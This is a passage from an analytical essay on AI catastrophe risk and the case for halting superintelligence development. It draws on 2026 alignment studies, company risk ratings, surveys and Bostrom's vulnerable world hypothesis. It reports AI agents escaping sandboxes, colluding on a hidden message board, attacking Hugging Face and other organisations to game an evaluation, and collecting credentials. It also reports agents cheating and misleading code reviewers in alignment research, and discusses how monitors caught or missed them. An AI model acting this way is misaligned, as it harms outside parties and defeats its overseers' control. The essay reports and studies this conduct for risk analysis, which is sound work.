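*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, provides the most encouraging evidence so far that developers can correct faults of this kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents research fixes for ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). For each failure, they assigned five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to a small open model that exhibited it.

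An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

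Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

For example, a method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero.

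For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so agents can make many attempts cheaply.

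The small models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than frontier models have. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a test closer to the problem superintelligence would pose, in which a weaker system has to align a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, with about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the index the researchers used. If people can't align the first superintelligence themselves, there may be no AI of nearly equal ability that they already trust to do it.

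Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents had cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same training hoping for a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

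The improvements may also have weakened instruction-following. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The study bears most directly on failures that people already know how to measure, and its methods are least suited to the hidden risks of a Type-0 technology. Chen and colleagues point out that agents cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for it, and that some failures may appear only after days of work. They also did not check whether the improvements would last if developers later trained the models heavily on other tasks, which is how MacDiarmid and colleagues produced misalignment.

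Newer models have also behaved better in some of the tests that worried people most. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could be solved only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of tasks, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 was also more capable, so ability and misbehaviour do not always rise together. Part of the drop may have occurred because Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent models that it was being tested.

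### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic also publishes an overall judgement of the risk in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and dangers. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) notes that the company had rated the alignment risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's rating for Opus 5 as "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

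Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its risk estimate to "low" in August. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) attributes the change to the company's greater uncertainty about its own judgement after its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the same rating in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), so that model did not prompt the increase, and kept it again for Mythos 5.2 in November.

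The company's later alignment assessment of the incidents gives grounds for both worry and reassurance. Pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. But the assessment found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise they had been given, which makes their behaviour reckless rather than a bid for power. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

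Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the rating. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not work against its oversight without being detected. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, though, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. The low rating therefore depends much more on the belief that the models are not secretly dangerous than on an ability to stop them if they are. One limitation the company lists is that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

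METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

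By November, some of the claims supporting Anthropic's case that the risk was low had weakened. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, though Anthropic did not think they were strong enough to undermine its case. He tentatively agrees that the risk is still low. But Anthropic assesses each new model by how it differs from the last, and he fears the company could dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds.

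The "low" rating is qualitative and applies to Anthropic's current models. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it without changing any claim in their book, because they expect the catastrophe to come from much more powerful systems. The change in the rating is still informative, since a company with good access to its own models became less confident about them within a few weeks.

### Expert estimates

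Yudkowsky has put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 95 per cent, and LeCun below 0.01 per cent. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent, close to Bengio's 20 per cent. These are well-known people with strong views, and surveys of less prominent researchers tend to give lower figures.

The largest survey of AI researchers on this risk is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median estimate was 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10 per cent for the chance that it would do so because people could not control it. The second estimate should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the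 two questions, but the result suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate.

Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found an even wider gap in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Superforecasters are good at questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Both surveys also predate the experiments of 2025 and 2026, and neither group had seen models like today's.

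Some experts may never have considered the arguments. Severin Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The rest could still have good reasons to expect AI to be safe, but they cannot have weighed and rejected that part of the case for danger.

These figures also allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, or that researchers solve the problem first, so they don't measure how likely AI is to be misaligned by default. A person might think there is a 40 per cent chance that someone will build superintelligence with roughly present methods, and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. That person's overall estimate of catastrophe from this source would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. Bengio's figure could therefore be compatible with a 50 per cent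 chance of misalignment by default, and even a 5 per cent estimate could come from someone who thinks superintelligence would be very dangerous but is unlikely to be built.

### From today's models to superintelligence

Today's models differ from a superintelligence in ways that weaken both the reassuring and the worrying evidence they provide. A model that cannot escape oversight has little to gain by trying, so its good behaviour may show only that it has had no real opportunity to misbehave. But much of the bad behaviour seen in today's models comes from confusion or artificial scenarios, and a more capable system might better understand what people want. Developers will probably also train superintelligence differently, and nobody knows which of today's faults would remain.

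A rough calculation shows that a current model passing a careful audit is only weak evidence that superintelligence would be safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence would be catastrophically misaligned by default. If it would be, today's model might still have an 80 per cent chance of passing, because it is too weak for the problem to show. If it would not be, the chance of passing might be 95 per cent. After a pass, the probability of catastrophic misalignment falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46 per cent.

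Bad results from specially designed scenarios are also weak evidence, since researchers who look hard for misbehaviour will probably find some whether or not advanced AI would be misaligned by default. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a 95 per cent chance of finding it if advanced AI would be misaligned and an 85 per cent chance if it would not. Finding it would then raise the probability of misalignment only from 50 to about 53 per cent. Anyone who dismisses the good results because the models are too weak should discount the bad ones for the same reason.

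The experiments are much better evidence about training itself. Betley and colleagues and MacDiarmid and colleagues show that present methods can produce broad tendencies that nobody intended, even by rewarding something as ordinary as cheating on a programming task. This supports the first two steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Chen and colleagues show that developers can quickly reduce many such tendencies once they can measure them, which makes the problem look more like a difficult engineering problem than an unavoidable result of training. These results don't settle whether a system much more capable than its developers would hide its faults, or whether those faults would be large enough to make it seek control.

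The claim that superintelligence would more likely than not be catastrophically misaligned therefore rests mainly on theory, and Gallow, MacAskill and Collier have identified gaps in that theory. The claim that the risk is substantial is much better supported. Nobody has shown how to check the goals of a system that may be able to deceive its examiners, and the company that rates the current risk as low says that sudden changes as systems scale up could prove it wrong. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be twice the risk that the developers in the worked example were willing to take, though it would not make catastrophe the default outcome in the ordinary sense.

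## Why halt development instead of policing users?

Governments usually deal with dangerous technology by controlling who may have it and what they may do with it. They license pilots, check the records of people who buy guns, and guard plutonium. Someone who thinks the risk from misaligned AI is substantial may still hope that such rules will be enough. The case for a halt, meaning any deliberate stop to the advance of the most capable AI systems, depends on showing that these rules would not be enough.

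### The argument in five premises

The case rests on five premises:

1. The danger comes from the system's own behaviour, whatever its users intend.
2. The system can do serious harm before its developers release it.
3. The harm may be irreversible.
4. No safeguard short of stopping would make the system safe in time.
5. Stopping is feasible.

Anyone who accepts all five, and thinks that delay would cost less than the disaster it prevents, should support a halt.

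Only the first premise follows from calling AI Type-0. That premise holds equally if a company launches misaligned AI under pressure from rivals, which would be Type-2a. Supporters of a halt therefore don't have to settle which label fits better.

The second premise needs separate evidence. Suppose a chemist invents a refrigerant that is harmless in the laboratory but destroys the ozone layer once a billion refrigerators contain it. The refrigerant could be a Type-0 technology, but banning its sale would be enough, and chemists could keep studying it. To justify stopping AI research as well as AI products, supporters of a halt have to show that a system can do damage while it is still in the laboratory.

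Bostrom's definition doesn't require irreversibility either, since civilization might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people. The third premise matters because, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, people may get no second attempt. Developers can delete a misbehaving model from their own computers, but that would achieve little if the model has copied itself to computers they don't control.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Even if ordinary care fails, extraordinary care might still succeed. Teller and his colleagues used calculations to address the fear of igniting the atmosphere, and nobody had to give up nuclear physics. The words "in time" also matter, because researchers might eventually learn to build superintelligence safely, but not before somebody builds it unsafely. Even if the premise is true today, it could be false in ten years.

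A technology can be extremely dangerous and still be impossible to stop. If one company halts development and its rivals continue, the only effect may be that the company loses its influence over what they build.

### From research to public use

Work on a new model usually starts with small experiments to test methods, followed by training. In pre-training, the longest part, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Many of these tasks involve running programs, so a model in training is already acting on real computers.

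Next, the company's employees start using the model for their own work, often while others are still testing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and relies more on the model's own alignment as the model gains wider access inside the company. Testers may also weaken a model's safeguards on purpose, because they learn little about how well a model can attack computers if it refuses to try.

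User screening starts only when the company releases the model to the public, either on its own servers or as a file that anyone can download. By then, the model may have spent months running programs and working with staff.

| Measure | Research and training | Internal use and testing | Release and public use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User screening | No effect | Can vet employees | Can exclude suspicious customers | Assumes the user is the danger |
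| Refusals | Still being taught | Often weakened for tests | Block many harmful requests | Useless if the model acts unasked |
| Monitoring | Can detect bad behaviour | Can detect bad behaviour | Works on the company's own servers | Someone has to respond in time |
| Containment | Can isolate the model | Harder, since useful work requires access | Very limited | One overlooked flaw may be enough |
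| Licensing | Only if the law covers training | Only if the law covers internal use | Can set conditions for release | Regulators have to judge the risk |
| Halt | Prevents new, more capable models | Leaves existing models in use unless it covers them too | Leaves released models in use unless it covers them too | Others may continue |

Lawmakers can require licences at as many stages as they choose. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Dario Amodei has proposed rules that would cover advanced models used inside companies as well as products, and would let regulators block training or release. If a regulator refuses a company a licence, the effect on that company is the same as a halt.

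User controls would remain necessary even after a successful halt, because existing models would still be around. The doomsday cult in Nielsen's example could still ask one of them for help with a virus. Screening and refusals are meant to prevent such misuse. They may also help a little with misalignment, since a company that screens its customers can be more selective about who connects its models to power stations or weapons. But screening customers cannot prevent accidents in a company's own laboratory, several of which happened in 2026.

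### Three incidents in 2026

The largest began in May, when OpenAI was training several research models it never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an AI agent left a note in shared software asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the later security response did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

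In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than it puts on released products. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (SC Media UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into other outside parties' systems, and later into OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on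 how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but the attack went ahead. It did not improve the agents' scores. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

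This looks more like cheating in an exam than trying to take over the world. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour, while Gallow's analysis of random desires gave little reason to expect it. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it is stronger than evidence from an invented office scenario, because the computers were real and nobody had written a story around them.

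On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes this to badly configured evaluations, and adds that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These attacks led Anthropic to doubt its own judgement of the risk. People made the initial mistake by leaving the tests connected to real targets, but the models then did real damage that nobody had requested.

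In the third incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error during training to get limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. (One news agency report gives the date as 2 September, but the 20th fits OpenAI's 11-day pause, which ended on 1 October.) The company has also been reviewing its models' earlier activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

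The incidents strongly support the first two premises. No customer was involved in any of them, so screening users would not have prevented them. They give much weaker support to the third premise, because the companies could repair the damage, nobody is known to have died, and all of the damage was tiny by Bostrom's standard of devastation.

### What the companies stopped

After the July breach, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also suspended work in which models could run programs or use tools to reach the internet, then approved individual projects to resume. Besides the breach,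 OpenAI was responding to evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards at that level during development, even for models the company does not plan to release. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, but no longer lets these models connect to the internet during training. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In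 November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it had held back to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had pushed pre-training of its next model back at least six weeks, from November to January, and would delay it further if safety work had not progressed enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also held back the full internal use of one advanced model and the general release of others, while smaller research projects continued.

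The companies made these decisions voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features of company policies, commitments to halt development if a model becomes dangerous before the company has adequate protections. Anthropic's pledge was once firmer, but in February 2026 the company revised its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A developer in a Type-2a race reasons this way because it regards stopping alone as pointless or worse. Anthropic still delayed its training nine months later, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to pause when it lacks such a lead.

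The pauses offer some support for the fifth premise, because they show that a leading company can interrupt its most important work for a few weeks and survive commercially. They provide little evidence about whether every developer in every country could stop for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also rejects the fourth premise, because he believes that careful developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

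He does want to slow down. One of his worries is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build even better ones. He suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself will start with 14 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's earlier essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he believes the driver has to stop. If self-improvement took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, waiting 14 days at each generation would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would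 add 12 to 18 months, which could be valuable if researchers used the time well. Häggström's comparison is persuasive if nobody knows where the edge is and the car has no other protection. Amodei would reply that developers can get better at seeing the dangers as they proceed, and that their competitors will not stop.

### Would better containment be enough?

The main objection to a halt is that companies can make their laboratories safer instead. Biologists study lethal viruses behind airlocks, and AI developers could likewise isolate their models, watch them closely and train them in stages, continuing only if each stage went well. OpenAI did something similar in August, running smaller training and testing projects before allowing its largest run to proceed.

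The best evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI's new monitoring system. When the company ran the records of the July incident through it, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, the system flagged the real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports both results. The September result is more convincing, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July. OpenAI can also now stop a model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. In August, the company estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered,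 far less than the cost of not training the models at all.

By 6 July, OpenAI had repaired the flaw its agents were using and believed it had solved the problem. Two days later the agents had rebuilt their message board by a different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Before training resumed in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. They found weaknesses in almost all of the few services it had kept connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI did not find an easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. Later that month METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

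A company that tests for flaws and finds many is safer than one that doesn't look, but a more capable model might find flaws that everyone else had missed. Developers can use their own strongest models to search first, as OpenAI does, but nobody knows whether the defenders would stay ahead. Monitoring works partly because present models often write down what they are about to do, so a system that concealed its plans would be much harder to catch.

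Containment also becomes less useful once a company wants to benefit from its model. For example, a drug-discovery system can't help produce drugs if it can't communicate with anyone. OpenAI's employees give models access to internal messages, program code and the wider internet, which makes the company depend more heavily on the model's own good behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the training guidelines OpenAI proposed in September do not cover internal or public use.

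Staged training resembles a halt more than the objection suggests. If a model fails its tests at one stage, the developer has to stop, permanently if nobody can fix the fault. The two proposals differ mostly when the evidence is unclear. A company training in stages may continue because it has found nothing seriously wrong, whereas under a halt it would first need positive evidence of safety. OpenAI has begun to ask for such evidence, in the form of safety cases, but it still judges the evidence itself.

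For today's models, the objection seems right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems in practice. Better monitoring would probably have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. The objection is much weaker for superintelligence, because the evidence comes from models that people could still outwit. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible as a claim about systems beyond some level of ability. That would justify stopping before that level, but not necessarily today. Even OpenAI accepts a limited version of this claim. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its view that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Häggström argues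 for stopping early because nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level lies.

### The climb to Armageddon

*AI safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) questions whether partial safety measures at least do no harm, as most people on both sides of this dispute assume. It gives the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to let her fall from higher up.

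They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will occur sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. They define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so none of the incidents of 2026 would count.

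An optimist might deny the first premise by saying that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people, and that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June are an example. Even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and with very powerful systems, falling behind once could be catastrophic.

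The argument is strong if one accepts its premises. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without safety measures, but would come later and kill 10 million with them. The measures would reduce expected deaths only if they had more than a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing the later failure.

But this assumes that nothing worse follows the small failure. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI developers who suffer a failure keep their chips, methods and most of their models, and can carry on from where they were. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI was training advanced models again within weeks. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that developers would continue after the small failure and reach the large one anyway. Expected deaths without safety measures are then 10,000 + 0.9 × 10 million, or 9.01 million. The measures would be worth having if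 they had more than about a 10 per cent chance of preventing the large failure.

A disaster that killed 10,000 people might frighten governments much more than the breach of Hugging Face did, which would make continued AI development less likely. Even so, leaving out safety measures in the hope of an accident that prompts a halt would mean accepting thousands of deaths for an uncertain political effect. It would also be reckless, because nobody can guarantee that the first failure would be small.

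The argument does not apply to a halt, as a reader points out in a LessWrong discussion of *AI safety*. The reader objects that Cappelen and colleagues overlook pausing or halting development, the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky demand. The climber goes higher with chalk, but a halt keeps her at four feet, so the third premise is false for a halt. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their reasoning.

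A short pause is harder to classify. If Anthropic spends its six weeks fixing security flaws and then trains a more powerful model by much the same methods, the pause could simply help development continue. It would do more than that if researchers used the time to learn whether the next model's goals were safe, and if the company were prepared to halt development when they could not tell.

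## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis say about giving up a technology?

Halting work on superintelligence would be a form of relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a technology's development. Bostrom thinks that restricting technology offers only limited protection, although his vulnerable world hypothesis might seem to recommend it, because people who stop drawing balls from the urn can't draw a black one. His reasons count much more heavily against some kinds of halt than against others.

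### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the world remains in the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom therefore considers four ways of preventing it:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that fewer of them would do something devastating.
3. Make preventive policing extremely effective.
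4. Make global governance effective.

Bostrom puts most of his hope in policing and governance, which he thinks could together stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to keep inventing things. He doesn't conclude that the world should adopt them, since the same powers could protect a despot from rebellion or let a bad world government entrench itself. He expects much less from changing people's motives. If one malicious person is enough to devastate civilization, halving the number of such people still leaves too many, and he guesses that halving it would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent.

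Restricting technology could mean anything from ending all invention to abandoning one project. Bostrom finds ending all invention "exceedingly unpromising". He counts scientific ideas, ways of organising people and even ideologies as technologies, so nearly all inventive activity in the world would have to stop, which he considers unrealistic. He also thinks that stopping it would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He calls this one "permanent stagnation". A society that had frozen its technology in 1900, for example, would never have antibiotics or a way to deflect an asteroid.

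### What Bostrom would give up

Bostrom is much more open to giving up particular lines of research. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. A uranium bomb requires a high concentration of uranium-235, which makes up only a small fraction of natural uranium. Enrichment plants usually concentrate it with thousands of centrifuges, which take up a lot of space. Lasers tuned to one isotope might do the same job in a smaller building that inspectors would find harder to spot. Bostrom doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for this risk, and thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder.

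Governments have not taken this view. American regulators licensed a commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers in 2012. Nobody built it, but in 2025 a company was seeking a licence for another. Companies can make money by selling reactor fuel, while everyone bears the added risk of nuclear proliferation.

Bostrom's broader principle is differential technological development, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He would have researchers avoid bioweapons altogether, hesitate before improving machines that synthesise DNA, and work on things like early detection of epidemics. The principle applies even if people will eventually develop everything they can, because it is much better for a vaccine to arrive before the virus. The world may also be better able to handle a dangerous technology that arrives later.

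People who work on dangerous technologies often say that if they don't develop them, somebody else will. Bostrom replies in note 34 that if a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery happened, the scientist should stop because the work would be a waste of time. If it does change when the discovery happens, even a difference of a month could matter.

Suppose a new technology carries a 1 per cent risk of devastating civilization in each month until defences are ready, and the defences will be ready 24 months after it arrives. The chance of avoiding devastation over that period is 0.99^24, or about 78.6 per cent. If the technology arrives a month later and the defences are still ready on the original date, the chance rises to 0.99^23, or about 79.4 per cent. If devastation means 1.2 billion deaths, that gain of 0.8 percentage points saves more than 9 million lives on average.

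The calculation depends on the defences arriving on time, and defences against misaligned AI may themselves depend on AI. Chen and colleagues used Claude to find ways of correcting misaligned models, and a halt that kept better models from researchers could slow such work. If a month's halt also delayed the defences by a month, the dangerous period would start later but last just as long.

### Where delay and caution stop helping

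Delaying a technology does not remove a lasting vulnerability. Some defences may be much harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop. Destruction might remain easier than defence even at "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for a stage at which people have nearly all the capabilities they could ever attain. If nothing can protect a city from a nuclear explosion, delaying "easy nukes" by ten years would have given people ten more years of normal life before the destruction began.

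One developer's caution achieves little if careless developers go ahead before the world has become stable by other means, which is more likely the more developers there are. Bostrom points out in note 10 that if many people can each take an action independently, someone almost certainly will.

For example, if each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance per year of launching a system that it shouldn't, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With 20 companies it is about 88 per cent. If one of the five companies halts, the chance falls from 41 to 34 per cent, which helps but leaves most of the danger in place.

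### Do these doubts apply to superintelligence?

Bostrom's examples of research to avoid come from nuclear physics, biology and geoengineering, and his paper does not discuss a halt on AI. He most harshly criticizes giving up technology in general, but halting superintelligence does not require that. People could still develop vaccines, batteries and many kinds of AI, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. A ban on superintelligence would then resemble a ban on laser enrichment, though much more would be at stake.

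Bostrom's point about lasting vulnerabilities may also be less troubling for misaligned AI than for "easy nukes". Cities would remain vulnerable to easy nukes however long the world waited, but researchers might one day learn to build superintelligence safely. If they did, the vulnerability would end and the halt could be lifted.

Unlike laser enrichment, superintelligence could speed up progress in almost every other field. Giving it up for good might keep humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, which would come close to permanent stagnation, although human researchers might still get there slowly. In later work on timing, Bostrom considers how long a delay would be worthwhile. Superintelligence would also be harder to give up without losing other useful technology, because the methods that might produce it also produce AI that is useful in places such as hospitals. As computers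 became cheaper and methods improved, more groups would be able to break the ban.

Bostrom's doubts therefore apply much more strongly to a halt by a single company or country, or to a permanent ban, than to a temporary halt that every leading developer observes. But such a temporary halt would require much of the global governance in his fourth route. He says this governance should be able to "regulate development races", among other things. States could restrict superintelligence worldwide only if they could make each other comply, perhaps with the help of controls on AI chips.

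### Joy, Kurzweil and the scale of relinquishment

People were arguing about relinquishment long before Bostrom's paper. In Wired magazine, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that researchers should give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He worried most about self-replication. A bomb does its damage once, but an engineered virus, a microscopic machine or an intelligent robot might make copies of itself, so a single laboratory accident could cause widespread damage.

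Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed defending the planet with a kind of immune system, made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as a human immune system sometimes does. He thought that developing shields against these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. If he was right, differential technological development would fail in these fields. He concluded that the only realistic choice left was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

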